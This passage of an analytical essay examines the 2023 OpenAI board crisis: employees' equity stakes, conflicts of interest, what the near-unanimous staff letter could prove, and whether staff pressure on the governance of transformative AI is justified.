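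This explains much about who had power over the board and why a structure designed to keep investors out did not protect it. The chapter is much weaker on why employees used that power. It concedes that outsiders may never fully understand the events, introduces its account with "one can imagine the following", and says it "can only speculate" about the board's miscalculation. It calls the anxieties of employees with units at stake "not difficult to imagine". Yet it states as fact that employees, "as profit-driven superstakeholders", used their leverage against the board to bring Altman back, and it offers no evidence about any signatory's reasons.

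Its own account of pay also undercuts the inference. It says that employees who receive only a salary prefer a stable company, because a risky one may lay them off, while equity makes people more willing to gamble for a large gain. By that reasoning, employees without units would also have opposed a decision that looked likely to destroy their employer. Owning units might explain why employees were so determined, but it isn't needed to explain the letter.

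The claim that equity encourages gambling also needs qualifying, because an employee with most of her wealth in one company might well want to sell some units and then have her employer act cautiously.

The directors did not present the dismissal as a choice between safety and profit, so reinstating Altman did not amount to choosing profit. The stronger argument for drift is indirect, which is that a board that cannot remove a chief executive it distrusts will have trouble refusing him later, when he does propose something profitable and dangerous.

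### Would a director with this stake have to step aside?

Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules do not require proof of a person's motives. Delaware's courts ask whether a director expects to gain financially from a decision in a way that the corporation or its shareholders generally will not, and whether the gain is large enough to affect her judgment. If so, she should leave the decision to others, even if she is honest.

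If the employee with $2.97 million in units had also sat on the board on Tuesday 21 November, a vote to reinstate Altman would probably have saved the sale, and a vote against could have cost her up to the full amount. That is enough money to matter to nearly anyone on a salary.

In an ordinary company, a director with a financial stake in the outcome could probably still vote, because she would gain in the same way as the shareholders she served. At OpenAI she would have served a charitable mission, which did not gain from a higher price for profit units, so the same stake would have given her a conflict of interest.

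OpenAI's own 2019 rule barring directors with a stake from voting was stricter, because it applied wherever the interests of investors and employees "may conflict" with the mission. A decision about the chief executive, two weeks before the end of a share sale that depended on him, seems to be such a case. If the rule still applied in 2023, she would have had to abstain.

It would also have applied to real directors. Sutskever and Brockman both worked at OpenAI and have since disclosed very large stakes. Sutskever voted to remove Altman and later to reinstate him, and on a strict reading he should not have taken part in either vote. That reading would have made the dismissal harder, because the three outside directors were one short of a majority of the six-member board. They could have acted alone only if the rules excluded members who had stepped aside when counting a majority.

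The comparison with directors is limited because the employees, unlike directors, had not promised to be neutral. Nobody expects factory workers to abstain from a strike vote just because they would benefit from higher pay. So the conflict test does not show that anyone did wrong by signing.

The practice of recusal does show how the directors should have treated the staff's opinion. A director who steps aside because of a financial interest can still tell her colleagues what she knows, and they can allow for her interest when they weigh it. The staff's views about Altman deserved a hearing on the same terms, but their preference could not replace an oversight judgment. The capture argument is most convincing here, because employees had a decisive influence on a question that most of them could not have voted on if they had been directors.

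### What a financial interest does not prove

Sutskever's behaviour is the best evidence that people with large stakes do not always act in their financial interest. Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* reported that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, and he voted to do so while the share sale was under way. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026) quotes him calling his change of sides a "Hail Mary", and by his account he was trying to save the company.

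Even his example is ambiguous. The directors had not foreseen how badly the dismissal would shake the company, so on the Friday he may not have thought he was risking his fortune. By the Monday he clearly knew the company was in danger, and saving it would protect his units as well as its research. The signatories' explanations are ambiguous in the same way, because employees protecting their units and employees protecting the research would both say "I wanted to save the company."

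Defenders of the letter can reply that this overlap is good. Companies give employees equity so that they will care whether the organisation survives, and a research laboratory that collapses does nothing for its mission. That is a fair reply to the claim that owning units corrupted the staff. But it holds only if what is good for the company is good for the mission, and OpenAI's founders created a separate board for cases where the two conflict.

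The limit on profits was supposed to reduce the conflict, because a holder who had reached it would gain nothing from further growth. In 2023 it was too high to have much effect on anyone. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculates that with a limit of 100 times its $13 billion investment, Microsoft would have had to receive $1.3 trillion to reach it.

The staff could also say that they joined after agreeing to put the Charter before their stakes, which suggests that they cared about more than money. Some certainly did. But a promise does not remove the temptation to break it, and directors, who also promise loyalty, still have to step aside when they have a conflict. The agreement also supports the critics, since the staff had accepted that the board might one day make a decision that cost them money. The staff could reply that they were objecting to the directors' competence,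 not to the cost.

The staff were not the only people with something to gain or lose. Microsoft's shares fell when the news broke, and Thrive was an investor as well as the buyer. On the board, D'Angelo ran a company with its own chatbot service, and all the directors had reputations and seats to defend. It is therefore inaccurate to describe the episode as greedy employees against selfless directors. But these other interests do not reduce the employees' own, and the outside directors had no profit units at stake.

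### Could anyone separate the motives?

If money drove the letter, employees with more units should have been more likely or quicker to sign it. Researchers could test this by matching the signatories against records of what each person owned and when they joined. No such comparison has been published.

Length of service would be especially useful to know, because OpenAI limited later share sales to longer-serving staff. In the 2024 sale, holders could sell only units granted more than two years before (Fortune, 2024). In 2025, sellers needed at least two years at the company (Fortune, 2025). If a similar rule applied in 2023, anyone who joined after late 2021 could not have sold any units. OpenAI had grown from around 100 people in early 2019 to about 770 by late 2023, so this group could have been a large share of the signatories.

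Critics could still say that newcomers expected to sell in a later year. A more basic problem is that almost everybody signed. Suppose half the staff could sell and half could not, and that 99 percent of the first half signed but only 95 percent of the second. That gives 381 and 366 signatures, a total of 747, which was the highest count reported that Monday. A few holidays and sick days could explain the difference of 15 people.

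We might learn more from the order in which people signed. About 500 had signed by early morning, before the list looked unanimous, and someone with the records could check whether they held more units than the colleagues who followed. Until OpenAI or a court releases those records, nobody can say how many people signed for the money. Outsiders can establish only that employees had a large financial interest in Altman's return.

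### How the stakes have grown

The sums at risk in 2023 look modest beside what came next.

| Sale by OpenAI staff and other holders | Valuation | Amount sold | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 to February 2024 | $80–86 billion | Up to $1 billion planned, possibly more | Investors led by Thrive |
| Late 2024 | $157 billion | About $1.5 billion | SoftBank |
| 2025 | $300 billion | $1 billion | SoftBank |
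| October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | Outside investors |
| August 2026 | $852 billion | About $7 billion | OpenAI |

About 400 people could take part in the sale in late 2024, for which SoftBank had set aside up to $1.6 billion, or an average of $4 million each. Negi's *OpenAI Tender Offer Explained* reports that more than 600 people sold in October 2025 and that roughly 75 of them reached the individual limit of $30 million. Those 75 would have received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total. Talk of "the employees' interest" therefore hides large differences between what an early researcher and a recent hire stand to gain.

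OpenAI used its own money to buy the stock in the latest sale (Walter, 2026, *OpenAI-Aktie*). Employees of a private company already depended on its managers to arrange a sale, and now they also depended on the company to pay for it. That gives them another reason to stay on good terms with the chief executive.

The October 2025 restructuring also removed the limit on what these holdings can be worth. Sutskever told the court in May 2026 that his stake was worth about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion six months earlier. Brockman, whose return staff had also called for in their letter, put his at about $30 billion. OpenAI is still private, though Brockman has signalled that it will be ready to list its shares in 2027, according to Ryan in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*.

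Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. After trading began on the first day, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held a combined $232 billion in equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is an average of nearly $44 million each, though the average says little about how the equity is distributed. According to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, the company's filing gives the total value of staff awards but not who holds them.

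Anthropic's employees mostly hold options, with an average purchase price of $2.91 a share. At the listing price of $83, someone with 10,000 of them had gained about $800,000. Non-founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day and another 35 percent after the company's annual results, so most of their wealth will depend on the share price for months. A board that dismissed the chief executive in that period would see within minutes how much it had cost its staff. Anthropic now has the scattered public shareholders that Hart and Zingales originally worried about, as well as the superstakeholders.

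Anthropic's rules give its staff a formal part in a dispute over its oversight. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust were meant to choose a majority of the board and keep the company faithful to its public purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. This is fairer in one respect than what happened at OpenAI, because anyone who buys the shares can read the rule beforehand. But the people who can use the rule own billions of dollars of stock, and under the test that OpenAI set for its directors in 2019, few of them could vote on a question where the share price and the mission conflicted.

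## What employees knew and what their signatures proved

Someone who stands to gain from a decision can still understand it better than anyone else. A surgeon earns money by operating, but patients still ask her whether they need the operation. OpenAI's employees had a financial interest in Altman's return, but they also worked with him and with the technology, while three of the four directors who dismissed him were part-time outsiders. Perhaps those directors should have deferred to people who knew more.

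Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026, made a general version of this argument. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the company's oversight committees that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". They are surely right about the models. A researcher who tests an unreleased model learns what it can do long before a regulator does, and a board would be foolish to ignore her.

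But employees can know a lot about models without knowing whether a chief executive has been honest with his board. The people who signed the staff letter took a position on several questions at once, and they knew far more about some of those questions than others.

### What staff could see

| Question | What most employees had to go on | What the directors had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Would the company survive without Altman? | Their own plans and their colleagues' | Guesses about what the staff would do |
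| Had the board handled the change competently? | Living through it | Their own reasons for acting as they did |
| Had Altman misled the board? | A brief public statement | Years of dealing with him, and material from senior managers |
| Who should replace the directors? | Public reputations | Public reputations and experience of the job |

The employees knew better than anyone whether the company would survive, because that depended on what they did next. But a patient also knows better than his doctor whether he will take his pills, and this doesn't show that the doctor prescribed the wrong ones. The directors needed to know how many people would leave, and only the staff could tell them, but that number had no bearing on whether Altman had been honest.

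Employees had also been through the handover themselves, so they didn't need a confidential memo to conclude that the directors had planned it badly. On the Sunday night, Sutskever used the company's messaging system to invite everyone to meet Emmett Shear, their third chief executive since Friday. Employees replied with a stream of middle-finger emojis, and most of the people in the building walked out, according to the news site Today in the Markets.

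Employees were less able to judge Altman's candour. Murati complained that he told one person one thing and another person the opposite. Employees who hear only one version notice nothing wrong until they compare notes, which is roughly what happened. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes how Murati, Toner and Sutskever began documenting his actions. Fortune (2026) reported from the trial that Sutskever's memo to the board also accused Altman of pitting his executives against one another. Directors had been surprised, too, to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, from which he said he did not benefit. An engineer with three happy years at the company could have known none of this, so her good opinion of Altman was evidence only of how he treated engineers.

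The information staff did receive may have misled them. On the Saturday, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote to employees that the dismissal was not over "malfeasance" or anything related to the company's finances, safety or security, Fortune reported. The WilmerHale lawyers later reached much the same conclusion about finances and safety. But a chief executive can deceive his directors even when the company is safe and solvent, and a worried employee could easily have read the memo as clearing him.

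Staff in 2023 could not learn much from former colleagues either. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper as writing in 2024 that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. She wrote that anyone who refused could lose vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's equity, but the possibility still gave many former employees a strong reason to keep quiet.

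That agreement later changed at least one researcher's opinion of Altman. Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, declared in a court filing that Altman "had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of it, according to Fortune (2025). Markov works for a competitor and was supporting Musk's side of a lawsuit, so his claim warrants some skepticism. Still, although he had worked at OpenAI, he gained this reason to distrust Altman only after the scandal over exit paperwork.

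The employees could fairly blame the directors for keeping them uninformed. At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit. The executives got no real explanation. But the staff still lacked the knowledge to judge the board's decision, just as a juror locked out of the courtroom during the evidence can't give a verdict, even if the judge locked her out.

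### How the names came in

Since the board explained so little, the staff got their account of the dismissal elsewhere. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup," according to Piedmont Exedra. The exact words are uncertain, because she was relaying secondhand reports and had lost her board seat over the affair. But both founders were popular, and they very likely called their friends that weekend.

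The two men also spent Friday night sketching out a new company and discussing which former colleagues to include, according to *Fortune*'s running account of the crisis, which cites the New York Times. An employee who hoped to be included had a reason to be seen on their side.

Staff did much of their thinking together over the weekend. People cancelled their Thanksgiving plans and packed into backyards around the Bay Area to hear speeches about what to do next, Brockman recalled in Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*. Staff also put growing pressure on Sutskever to change sides, The Irish Times reported. None of this is sinister, and most workforces in a crisis would do the same, but people who gather like this tend to come away with the same opinion.

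Employees signed the letter very quickly. It mentioned Microsoft's offer, which Nadella had announced only around midnight, and had about 500 names by morning, so most of those people must have read it, decided and signed overnight. By Tuesday evening, all but 20 people on the payroll had signed, according to Today in the Markets.

Employees signed by name, and other people could read the names. Brockman said that so many employees signed at once that they temporarily crashed Google Docs, which suggests a shared document where colleagues could watch the list grow, though it is unclear exactly who had access. AIPressRoom's *95 Percent of OpenAI Employees Threaten to Follow Sam Altman* shows that journalists could soon count the signatures. With a list that nearly complete, anyone with a staff directory could work out who was missing.

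Sutskever and Murati were among the earliest to sign, and their names probably persuaded many colleagues. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman, so colleagues could reasonably take his signature as a sign that the case against Altman was wrong. Murati had been the board's own choice to take over. Yet neither had decided that the complaints were false. At the 2026 trial, Murati testified that Altman had at times been deceptive with her, Khaleej Times reported, and both said they had backed him because they feared the company would collapse. Their signatures looked to colleagues like testimony about Altman, but they reflected that fear.

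### Signing to stay out of Microsoft

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, also signed, and Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in 2026. She told the jury she had feared that without Altman, OpenAI's employees would end up at Microsoft, which she thought was even less likely to be devoted to safety. At the time, she thought his return was "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate", according to Sarkari Forms. Piedmont Exedra's court report confirms that she testified, that she was at OpenAI during the crisis and that the new directors' lack of safety experience worried her, but it doesn't include this answer.

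Campbell signed a letter in which employees threatened to go to Microsoft because she did not want everyone to go to Microsoft. That reason is peculiar, but it makes sense once enough people have signed. If an employee believes that most of her colleagues will leave unless Altman returns, then his return is the only way to keep the company she joined, whatever she thinks of him. Each new signature made a mass departure more believable, which gave people who dreaded it another reason to sign.

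The directors therefore could not assume that all 745 signers endorsed Altman, or that all of them wanted to work at Microsoft.

These explanations came two and a half years later, from people who had reasons to distance themselves from the letter. Campbell had left in late 2024, after OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team. Sutskever had to explain why he had voted to dismiss Altman and then, within days, signed a letter to bring him back. But Murati gave a similar account, and so did Toner, who had been on the other side of the dispute. In May 2024, in what Hetzner (2024) described as her first extensive remarks since the crisis, Toner said employees had heard of only two possible outcomes: either Altman would return immediately with a new board, or OpenAI would fall apart. She thought it was natural for them to want him back, given that choice.

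### Were people afraid not to sign?

Toner gave a second explanation in the same interview. She said that people were frightened of crossing Altman because staff had seen him retaliate against critics, and that outsiders underestimated this fear.

Later events make the fear believable but don't prove it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, was one of the very few who did not sign, and OpenAI fired him in 2024. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he says a company lawyer had asked him beforehand whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing "during the OpenAI board events". OpenAI accused him of sharing a document containing sensitive information, which he denied. He says the company also told him that a major reason for the firing was a memo about weak security that he had sent to board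 members. His refusal to sign may therefore have had nothing to do with it. But an employee who read the lawyer's question would probably hesitate before refusing to sign another letter.

In May 2024, after a run of departures among safety staff, Fortune (2024) noted that many dozens of employees still worked on AI safety and asked whether they felt able to speak out. Korbak and his colleagues wrote in 2026 that their firing had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". They were defending themselves, and they also praised OpenAI's culture as open until the week they were fired, which is hard to reconcile with Toner's account of a staff too frightened to dissent in 2023.

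All of this evidence dates from after the letter. Sutskever, Murati and Campbell said they signed because the company was in danger. Toner had an obvious motive to think that the staff who defeated her were scared. Her claim is plausible, but it is impossible to tell from public evidence how many other employees signed because they feared Altman.

### How much 745 people know

If all 745 employees signed sincerely, their agreement could be evidence that they were right. Condorcet's jury theorem supports that inference if they judged independently and each was more likely to be right than wrong.

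In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a group should judge better than its members. His *jury theorem* applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Each person has the same chance of being right and judges independently, so one person's mistake does not make another's more likely. If each person's chance of being right is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

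If three people are each right 55 percent of the time, their majority is right about 57 percent of the time. All three are right about 17 percent of the time (0.55³), and exactly two are right about 41 percent of the time (3 × 0.55² × 0.45). With 745 such people, the majority is right 99.7 percent of the time.

The 55 percent is an assumption, since nobody knows how often OpenAI's employees would have judged Altman correctly. The assumption that they judged independently is much bigger, and it is plainly false, because they read the same memo, gathered in the same backyards and saw the same two names on the list.

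Statisticians measure this kind of dependence with a correlation, written *r*. At 0, one person's errors reveal nothing about anyone else's, and at 1, everybody is right or wrong together. A common shortcut then gives the number of independent people that a group of *n* is worth:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

With an assumed correlation of 0.2 between their judgments, the 745 employees are equivalent to 745 ÷ (1 + 744 × 0.2) = 745 ÷ 149.8, or about five independent people. If each of those five is right 55 percent of the time, their majority is right about 59 percent of the time.

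| Assumed correlation | Independent people the 745 are worth | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 745 | 99.7% |
| 0.01 | 88 | 83% |
| 0.05 | about 20 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 59% |
| 1 | 1 | 55% |

Even a tiny correlation between employees' judgments removes most of the evidence that their numbers would otherwise provide. Adding more people barely helps, because the formula's result can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*. At a correlation of 0.2, a million employees would provide only about as much evidence as five independent ones.

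What each person knows matters much more than the headcount. If each employee had a 70 percent chance of being right about whether the handover was competent, a majority of those five would be right about 84 percent of the time. But if what they had heard about Altman's honesty was slightly misleading, so that each had only a 45 percent chance of being right, a majority of the five would be right about 41 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. If 745 people each had that 45 percent chance and judged independently, their majority would almost always be wrong.

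The total also doesn't fit the comforting version of the theorem. If Altman's return had been the right answer, and the 770 employees had judged independently and been right 55 percent of the time, about 424 would have signed, and a total of 745 would essentially never occur. Either the question was so easy that almost everybody got it right, or people did not decide independently. Both are probably true, since it was easy to see that the company was in danger, and people moved together on the rest.

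### Preference falsification

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for publicly misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. An employee who thinks the board was right but signs because her manager has signed is falsifying her preference.

Kuran's work also shows how little a public count can reveal about private opinion. In a group of ten colleagues, the first might sign a letter whatever happens, the second only after seeing one name, the third after seeing two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. All ten would sign. But if the second person needed two names instead of one, only the first person would sign, even though nobody but the second had changed.

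OpenAI's first signatories were its most senior people and several hundred others, which was more than enough to bring in nearly everyone who was waiting for others to sign.

People can wait for others to sign without falsifying their preferences. A junior engineer may sign only after others do because she trusts colleagues who know more than she does, or because a threat to resign makes sense only if many people join it. Kuran's term fits only a signer who wanted the dismissal to stand, and no signer is publicly known to have admitted wanting that. It doesn't fit Campbell, Murati or Sutskever, who each wanted Altman back given the alternatives and said so by signing.

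### What near-unanimity still told the board

A defender of the letter can accept all of this and still argue that the 97 percent signing rate is meaningful. Plenty of office petitions have senior people's names at the top, but hardly any are signed by almost the whole staff. The signatories included people with good reason to want a strong board, such as Campbell. If many employees had privately seen Altman lie, one might expect more than 20 or so not to sign.

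The directors should have given the letter some weight as evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose they were 80 percent sure that they had judged Altman correctly, and that a letter like this had a 90 percent chance of appearing if they were wrong about him and a 60 percent chance if they were right, because staff would fear a collapse either way. They should then be (0.8 × 0.6) ÷ (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 73 percent, sure. These inputs are guesses, but similar ones would also lower the directors' confidence only a little, because the letter would probably have appeared even if they were right.

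The same letter deserved far more weight on other questions, because it was strong evidence that the staff had lost confidence in the directors and fairly strong evidence that many would leave. A board could sensibly have continued to think that he had misled it while concluding that it couldn't run the company without him.

Korbak and his colleagues mention a later petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which 394 OpenAI employees signed when the company employed thousands. They were a much smaller share of the staff, but each of them could have declined to sign, as most of their coworkers did. Their signatures may therefore be better evidence of what they believed.

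### Tests of a considered judgment

The mathematics and Kuran's work both suggest what a board should look for before it treats a workforce's opinion as a judgment.

To judge the chief executive's honesty, employees need to know at least the gist of the case against him and his answer to it. Without these, each employee's judgment may be no better than a guess, and adding more people doesn't make the group more likely to be right. The directors did not tell employees enough to meet this standard.

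Employees also need time to learn what happened. Lawyers spent about three months reviewing the dismissal, longer than any workforce in a crisis could wait. But a week would have given others a chance to answer the first account of events, and let employees who had spent the weekend gathered in backyards talk to people outside those gatherings. Rivals were already courting OpenAI's customers and researchers, which is the usual objection to waiting. That is a reason for a board to act fast, but it doesn't make an overnight signature any better informed.

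A secret ballot, like the one German workers use to elect directors, would have let employees vote without fear, but their judgments would still not have been independent, because they had all heard the same speeches. It would also have helped Altman, because if 90 percent had backed him in secret, nobody could now say that they had been frightened into it.

Finally, separate demands need separate votes. In a hypothetical group of 100 employees, 40 want Altman back but would keep the board, 35 want the board gone but would not have Altman back, and 25 want both. All 100 might sign a single letter making both demands, because the 75 who want only one care more about the demand they support than the one they oppose. In separate votes, 65 would support Altman's return and 60 would support the directors' departure. Each demand would win a majority, but only 25 of the 100 people who signed the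 letter want both.

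## Whether a leader's control of transformative AI changes the answer

Suppose OpenAI's staff had voted in secret, after a week of hearing both sides, and 90 percent had still wanted Altman back. The vote would have given the directors good evidence of what about 770 employees believed, but not of what everyone else believed, and OpenAI's mission concerned all of humanity.

The artificial general intelligence that OpenAI hoped to build could well be *transformative AI*, meaning AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. OpenAI had no such AI in November 2023, but whoever runs the company when the technology arrives may have taken the job years earlier, so a fight over the chief executive today could settle who controls it later. This could weaken the employees' claim to a say, because so many outsiders would live with the consequences, or strengthen it, because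 few outsiders would be in a position to object.

### Everyone has a claim

The *all-affected principle* is the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Many people like it for its simplicity, according to *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray 2024). It departs from the usual picture of democracy, in which the citizens of a territory govern themselves. For example, if a factory poisons a river that flows across a border, the principle holds that people who drink from it on the other side should have some influence, even though they have no vote under the usual picture.

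A village is voting on whether to dam a stream, and only people whom the result will affect may vote. Farmers downstream will lose their water if the dam is built and lose nothing if it isn't. Nobody can tell whether the farmers qualify until the result is in, and the result depends on whether they vote. To apply the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) that the vote include everyone whom any of the possible decisions might affect, which on many questions is nearly everybody.

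By this standard, the staff letter represented almost no one, because its 745 signers were about one in 11 million people alive.

Employees can reply that the decision affected them far more than it affected a farmer in Peru. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss whether people should get more votes on decisions that matter more to them. If each OpenAI employee's vote counted 10,000 times as much as an outsider's because her job is at risk, the 770 employees would have 7.7 million votes against about 8 billion, or roughly 0.1 percent of the total. To match the rest of the world, each would need a vote worth more than 10 million outsiders' votes. Weighting votes this way would give the staff nearly every vote on the office's opening hours, which hardly matter to anyone else.

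Angell and Huseby also consider a rule proposed by Goodin and a colleague, under which everyone gets the same total voting power and chooses how to divide it among decisions. Suppose each person gets 100 points. If all 770 employees use all their points on the choice of chief executive, they have 77,000 points, which outsiders match if one person in 100,000 worldwide uses a single point. So employees do better under this rule, but only if almost nobody outside the company uses points on the decision.

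The rival *all-subjected* principle, that people should have a say in rules they have to obey, seems to favor OpenAI's employees, who had to follow the board's decisions when the farmer in Peru did not. But Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), writing about votes on laws in *Enfranchising all subjected*, found serious difficulties in even the best version of this principle. They suggest treating it as one part of the all-affected principle, which has to supplement it anyway. That leaves the employees with the claim that workplace democrats already make for them, to a voice in how their employer governs them.

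*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's expansive reading of the principle is the only coherent one, and that on this reading the principle can no longer serve its original purpose of determining who belongs to a decision-making group. That is a fair objection to using it as a voting rule, though nobody proposes a world election for OpenAI's chief executive. The principle still counts against defending the employees' letter on the grounds that the people affected had spoken, since almost none of them had.

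When a group can't give everyone a vote, one alternative is to limit what it may do to the people it leaves out. A board with a duty to outsiders is an attempt to set such a limit.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Organisations can usually correct their mistakes about leaders. A supermarket that keeps a bad chief executive loses some money and replaces him next year. With transformative AI, a mistake might be permanent, because the leader might release a system that nobody can control or use one to gain a position from which nobody can remove him.

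A little arithmetic shows why this matters to a board. Let *q* be the chance that the leader is unfit. Suppose that wrongly removing a fit leader costs 10 and that keeping an unfit one costs *C*. Keeping him is the cheaper choice, on average, only if

*q* × *C* < (1 − *q*) × 10, which means *q* < 10 ÷ (10 + *C*).

Suppose dismissing a fit leader does 10 units of harm. If keeping an unfit leader does the same harm, the board should keep its leader as long as he is more likely fit than not. If keeping an unfit leader does 90 units of harm, the board should keep him only if the chance that he is unfit is below 10 percent. At 990 units, that chance has to be below 1 percent, so a board that is 98 percent sure its chief executive is fit should still dismiss him, and employees who are just as sure have no reason to be offended.

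But hardly anybody could pass a 99 percent test, and the replacement would have to pass it too. In November 2023 the directors chose Emmett Shear as the replacement over a weekend, and they can't have known much about him. The calculation only makes sense as a comparison between two people, and a careless appointment is as dangerous as a careless reinstatement when the stakes are high. High stakes also make it worse to scatter a laboratory's staff, or to send them to a company with no mission, because that would be hard to undo too. Irreversibility is therefore a reason for the directors to have planned the dismissal much better, and not to let a deadline set by other people settle the matter.

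The argument from concentrated power doesn't depend on such guesses. Customers who can leave, competitors, regulators, courts, staff and a board all constrain an ordinary chief executive. If one company's AI is far ahead of the rest, its customers have no comparable alternative, and even a government may need the company more than the company needs it. *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, describes an early case. The Trump administration labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused the Pentagon's terms, yet the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model left the government more dependent on the company than before.

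A board can dismiss a chief executive without proving that he has broken a law, which a government usually cannot do. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, describes how little power the government might have under a federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026. To halt the training of a dangerous model, the Commerce Secretary would have had to show a single court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would have expired after 45 days. Wiblin is a critic of the bill, and Anthropic has said that it will rewrite the part limiting the states' powers. If the final law resembles the draft, a board's power to dismiss the chief executive will be one of the quickest checks available, but it will not work against a leader whose staff can reverse the dismissal.

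None of this shows that the 2023 board was acting to prevent a catastrophe. WilmerHale's lawyers found that it was not, and Murati agreed. The directors said they could no longer believe their chief executive, and a board in that position would struggle to notice a catastrophe coming.

### Nobody elected the directors either

Anyone who uses the all-affected principle against the staff has to use it against the board as well. A farmer in Peru had no more say in choosing Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo than in choosing OpenAI's engineers, and if 745 employees are too few to speak for humanity, four directors are too.

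The directors' defenders can answer that the directors' authority came from their duty, not from how many people supported them. A court-appointed guardian likewise has the right to decide for a child who didn't choose her because she has a duty to that child. The neighbours may love the child and may even be wiser than the guardian, but they have no such duty. This is a good answer, but it is weaker for OpenAI's directors, because a court supervises a guardian and hardly anyone was in a position to supervise them.

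Oversight bodies can also fail quietly. When Google bought DeepMind, a British AI company, in 2014, it agreed that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. Lovely writes that the board met only once, in 2015. In 2017 DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google. Google raised pay and stock awards for them and their staff, and the founders stayed.

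If a board has stopped meeting, or consists of the chief executive's friends, the employees may be the only people who know what is happening and can do something about it. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic made this case in a 2024 letter reported by The Hill, writing that without effective government oversight they were "among the few people" able to make the companies answer to the public. Kate Andrias, in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, argues that such workers notice risks before regulators and lawmakers can. Wiblin adds that events may move too fast for legislation, and that companies listen because they fear losing staff who decide they work for the villains.

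The 2024 letter asked companies not to silence people who criticise them over risks. Letting employees give evidence to others fits the idea of employees as a check much better than letting them choose a chief executive does.

The captured-board argument also doesn't fit November 2023 well. The old board had many faults, but it was hardly under Altman's control, since it had just dismissed him. The worry about capture applies more strongly to the next board, whose chair the staff letter had proposed by name. If that board ever fails to restrain a chief executive, employees might have good reason to pressure it.

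### Restraining a leader or freeing one

That possibility suggests a compromise in which staff pressure that restrains a powerful leader would be easier to justify than pressure that frees him from oversight. Employees who threaten to leave unless a company tests a model before releasing it would have a better case than those who threaten to leave unless the board reinstates an executive it distrusts.

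Two decent reasons support the distinction. A delay can usually be ended later, whereas a leader who has defeated his board may be very hard to remove. Restraint also tends to cost employees money, so if staff who own equity ask their employer to give up a contract or postpone a product, financial interest can't be their motive.

The danger is that "restrain" comes to mean "push in the direction I like". The test is whether supporters would accept the same tactic for the opposite end. If the directors of a safety-minded company dismissed its chief executive for delaying a profitable model, nearly all the staff might threaten to leave unless he returned and the directors resigned. Many people who disliked the OpenAI letter would be tempted to support these employees, who would be doing the same thing as OpenAI's employees and would have no better claim to choose the board.

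The distinction can pass this test if it depends on whether someone independent of the leader can still examine and remove him after the staff have won, not on whether he is cautious or bold.

| Staff threaten to leave unless... | Oversight of the leader afterwards |
|---|---|
| the board takes back a bold chief executive and resigns | Weaker |
| the board takes back a cautious chief executive and resigns | Weaker |
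| the board explains a dismissal to an outside investigator | Stronger |
| executives let outsiders test new models | Stronger |
| executives drop outside tests that delay new models | Weaker |

Someone who accepts both the second row, which supporters of caution will dislike, and the fourth, which supporters of speed will dislike, is applying a principle rather than favoring a side.

Even this version doesn't settle everything, because people disagree about who counts as an overseer. Early in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter reported in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They wanted their employers to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. The signatories believed they were restraining their companies, but an official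 might say they were helping the companies defy an elected government.

The signatories have the stronger argument here, because the Pentagon was acting as a customer. Refusing to sell it something does not remove anybody's power to regulate the seller. If the staff had asked their companies to ignore a court order or break a safety law, the official would be right.

The distinction also concerns only whether the pressure is justified, not whether the demand is wise. Employees could demand a useless outside test, or delay a medicine for no good reason. The distinction is best used to decide how strong employees' reasons must be. Staff who want to weaken the oversight of a leader should have to give much stronger reasons than staff who want to add to it.

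### Google's ethics council

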